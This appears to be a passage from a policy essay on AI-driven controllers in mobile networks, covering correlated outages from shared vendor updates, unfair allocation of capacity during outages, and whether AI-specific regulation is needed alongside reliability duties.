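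When operators' failures are linked, a phone is also less likely to be able to fall back on another company's network for emergency calls. Suppose each of two operators has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major failure on the night of a software update. The chance that both networks fail is 1 in a million if the failures are independent, but it could be close to 1 in 1,000 if both operators install the same update from the same vendor.

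Agarwal and Nene make a similar point about global suppliers, citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to conventional security software disrupted airports and other services around the world. Operators that share a supplier could reduce the risk by installing its updates on different days. They would need to coordinate the dates, and a regulator may be the only body that knows which networks depend on the same software.

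### Who gets the capacity

A controller can also treat customers unfairly while the network is working. Agarwal and Nene give examples of software that varies service by phone brand, misjudges demand in a region, or restores service to the wrong users first after an outage. They present these as plausible incidents, not documented cases, so it is unknown how often operators' systems do this.

A controller can produce unfair results even if its designer is unbiased. Suppose a storm cuts power to two sites and the operator has one generator. The first site serves 2,000 heavy users who together normally download 6,000 gigabytes a day. The second serves 3,000 light users who together download 3,000. A controller rewarded for restoring traffic would choose the first site, while one rewarded for reconnecting people would choose the second. If light users tend to be poorer or older, the controller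 rewarded for traffic would repeatedly favour richer or younger customers without using any information about income or age.

The EU's open internet rules require providers to treat traffic equally, but allow some reasonable forms of traffic management. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down comparable FCC rules in January 2025. The EU rules are poorly suited to preventing unequal service between areas, because they focus on how a provider treats different kinds of traffic. A controller could treat every packet at a site alike and still give whole districts worse service.

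To detect this, an operator would have to compare service between places and groups of customers instead of looking only at the average. The amended AI Act lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for certain harmful biases when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, but it does not require them to look for these biases. For many networks, comparing speeds and repair times by district would be a less intrusive first step.

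### Are AI-specific rules needed?

One argument for relying on existing duties is that customers are equally cut off whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network made the mistake. No published account traces the large outages described earlier to a learned controller, so a law limited to AI might have missed all of them. Such a law would also give companies a reason to dispute whether a program counts as AI. A duty to keep emergency calls working avoids that dispute and leaves operators free to choose the safest method.

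Outage duties mostly apply after service has failed, and they fall mainly on the operator. They do little to make a model supplier disclose known weaknesses before the operator installs its product, and they can miss gradual harm, such as a controller that slowly gives worse service to one area. These gaps are the strongest reasons for AI-specific rules, and Agarwal and Nene's examples show why an ordinary security report would not cover such problems.

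The two approaches can work together. Reliability duties should cover every kind of software, because the evidence so far gives no reason to exempt conventional programs. Rules about learned systems could focus on getting regulators and operators information they currently lack. Operators could state on outage forms which model and version, if any, was responsible for the change. Suppliers could be required to tell every affected customer about a serious fault. In the example, the regulator could then find out which other operators had installed the same update and warn them before their agents switched off the wrong band.
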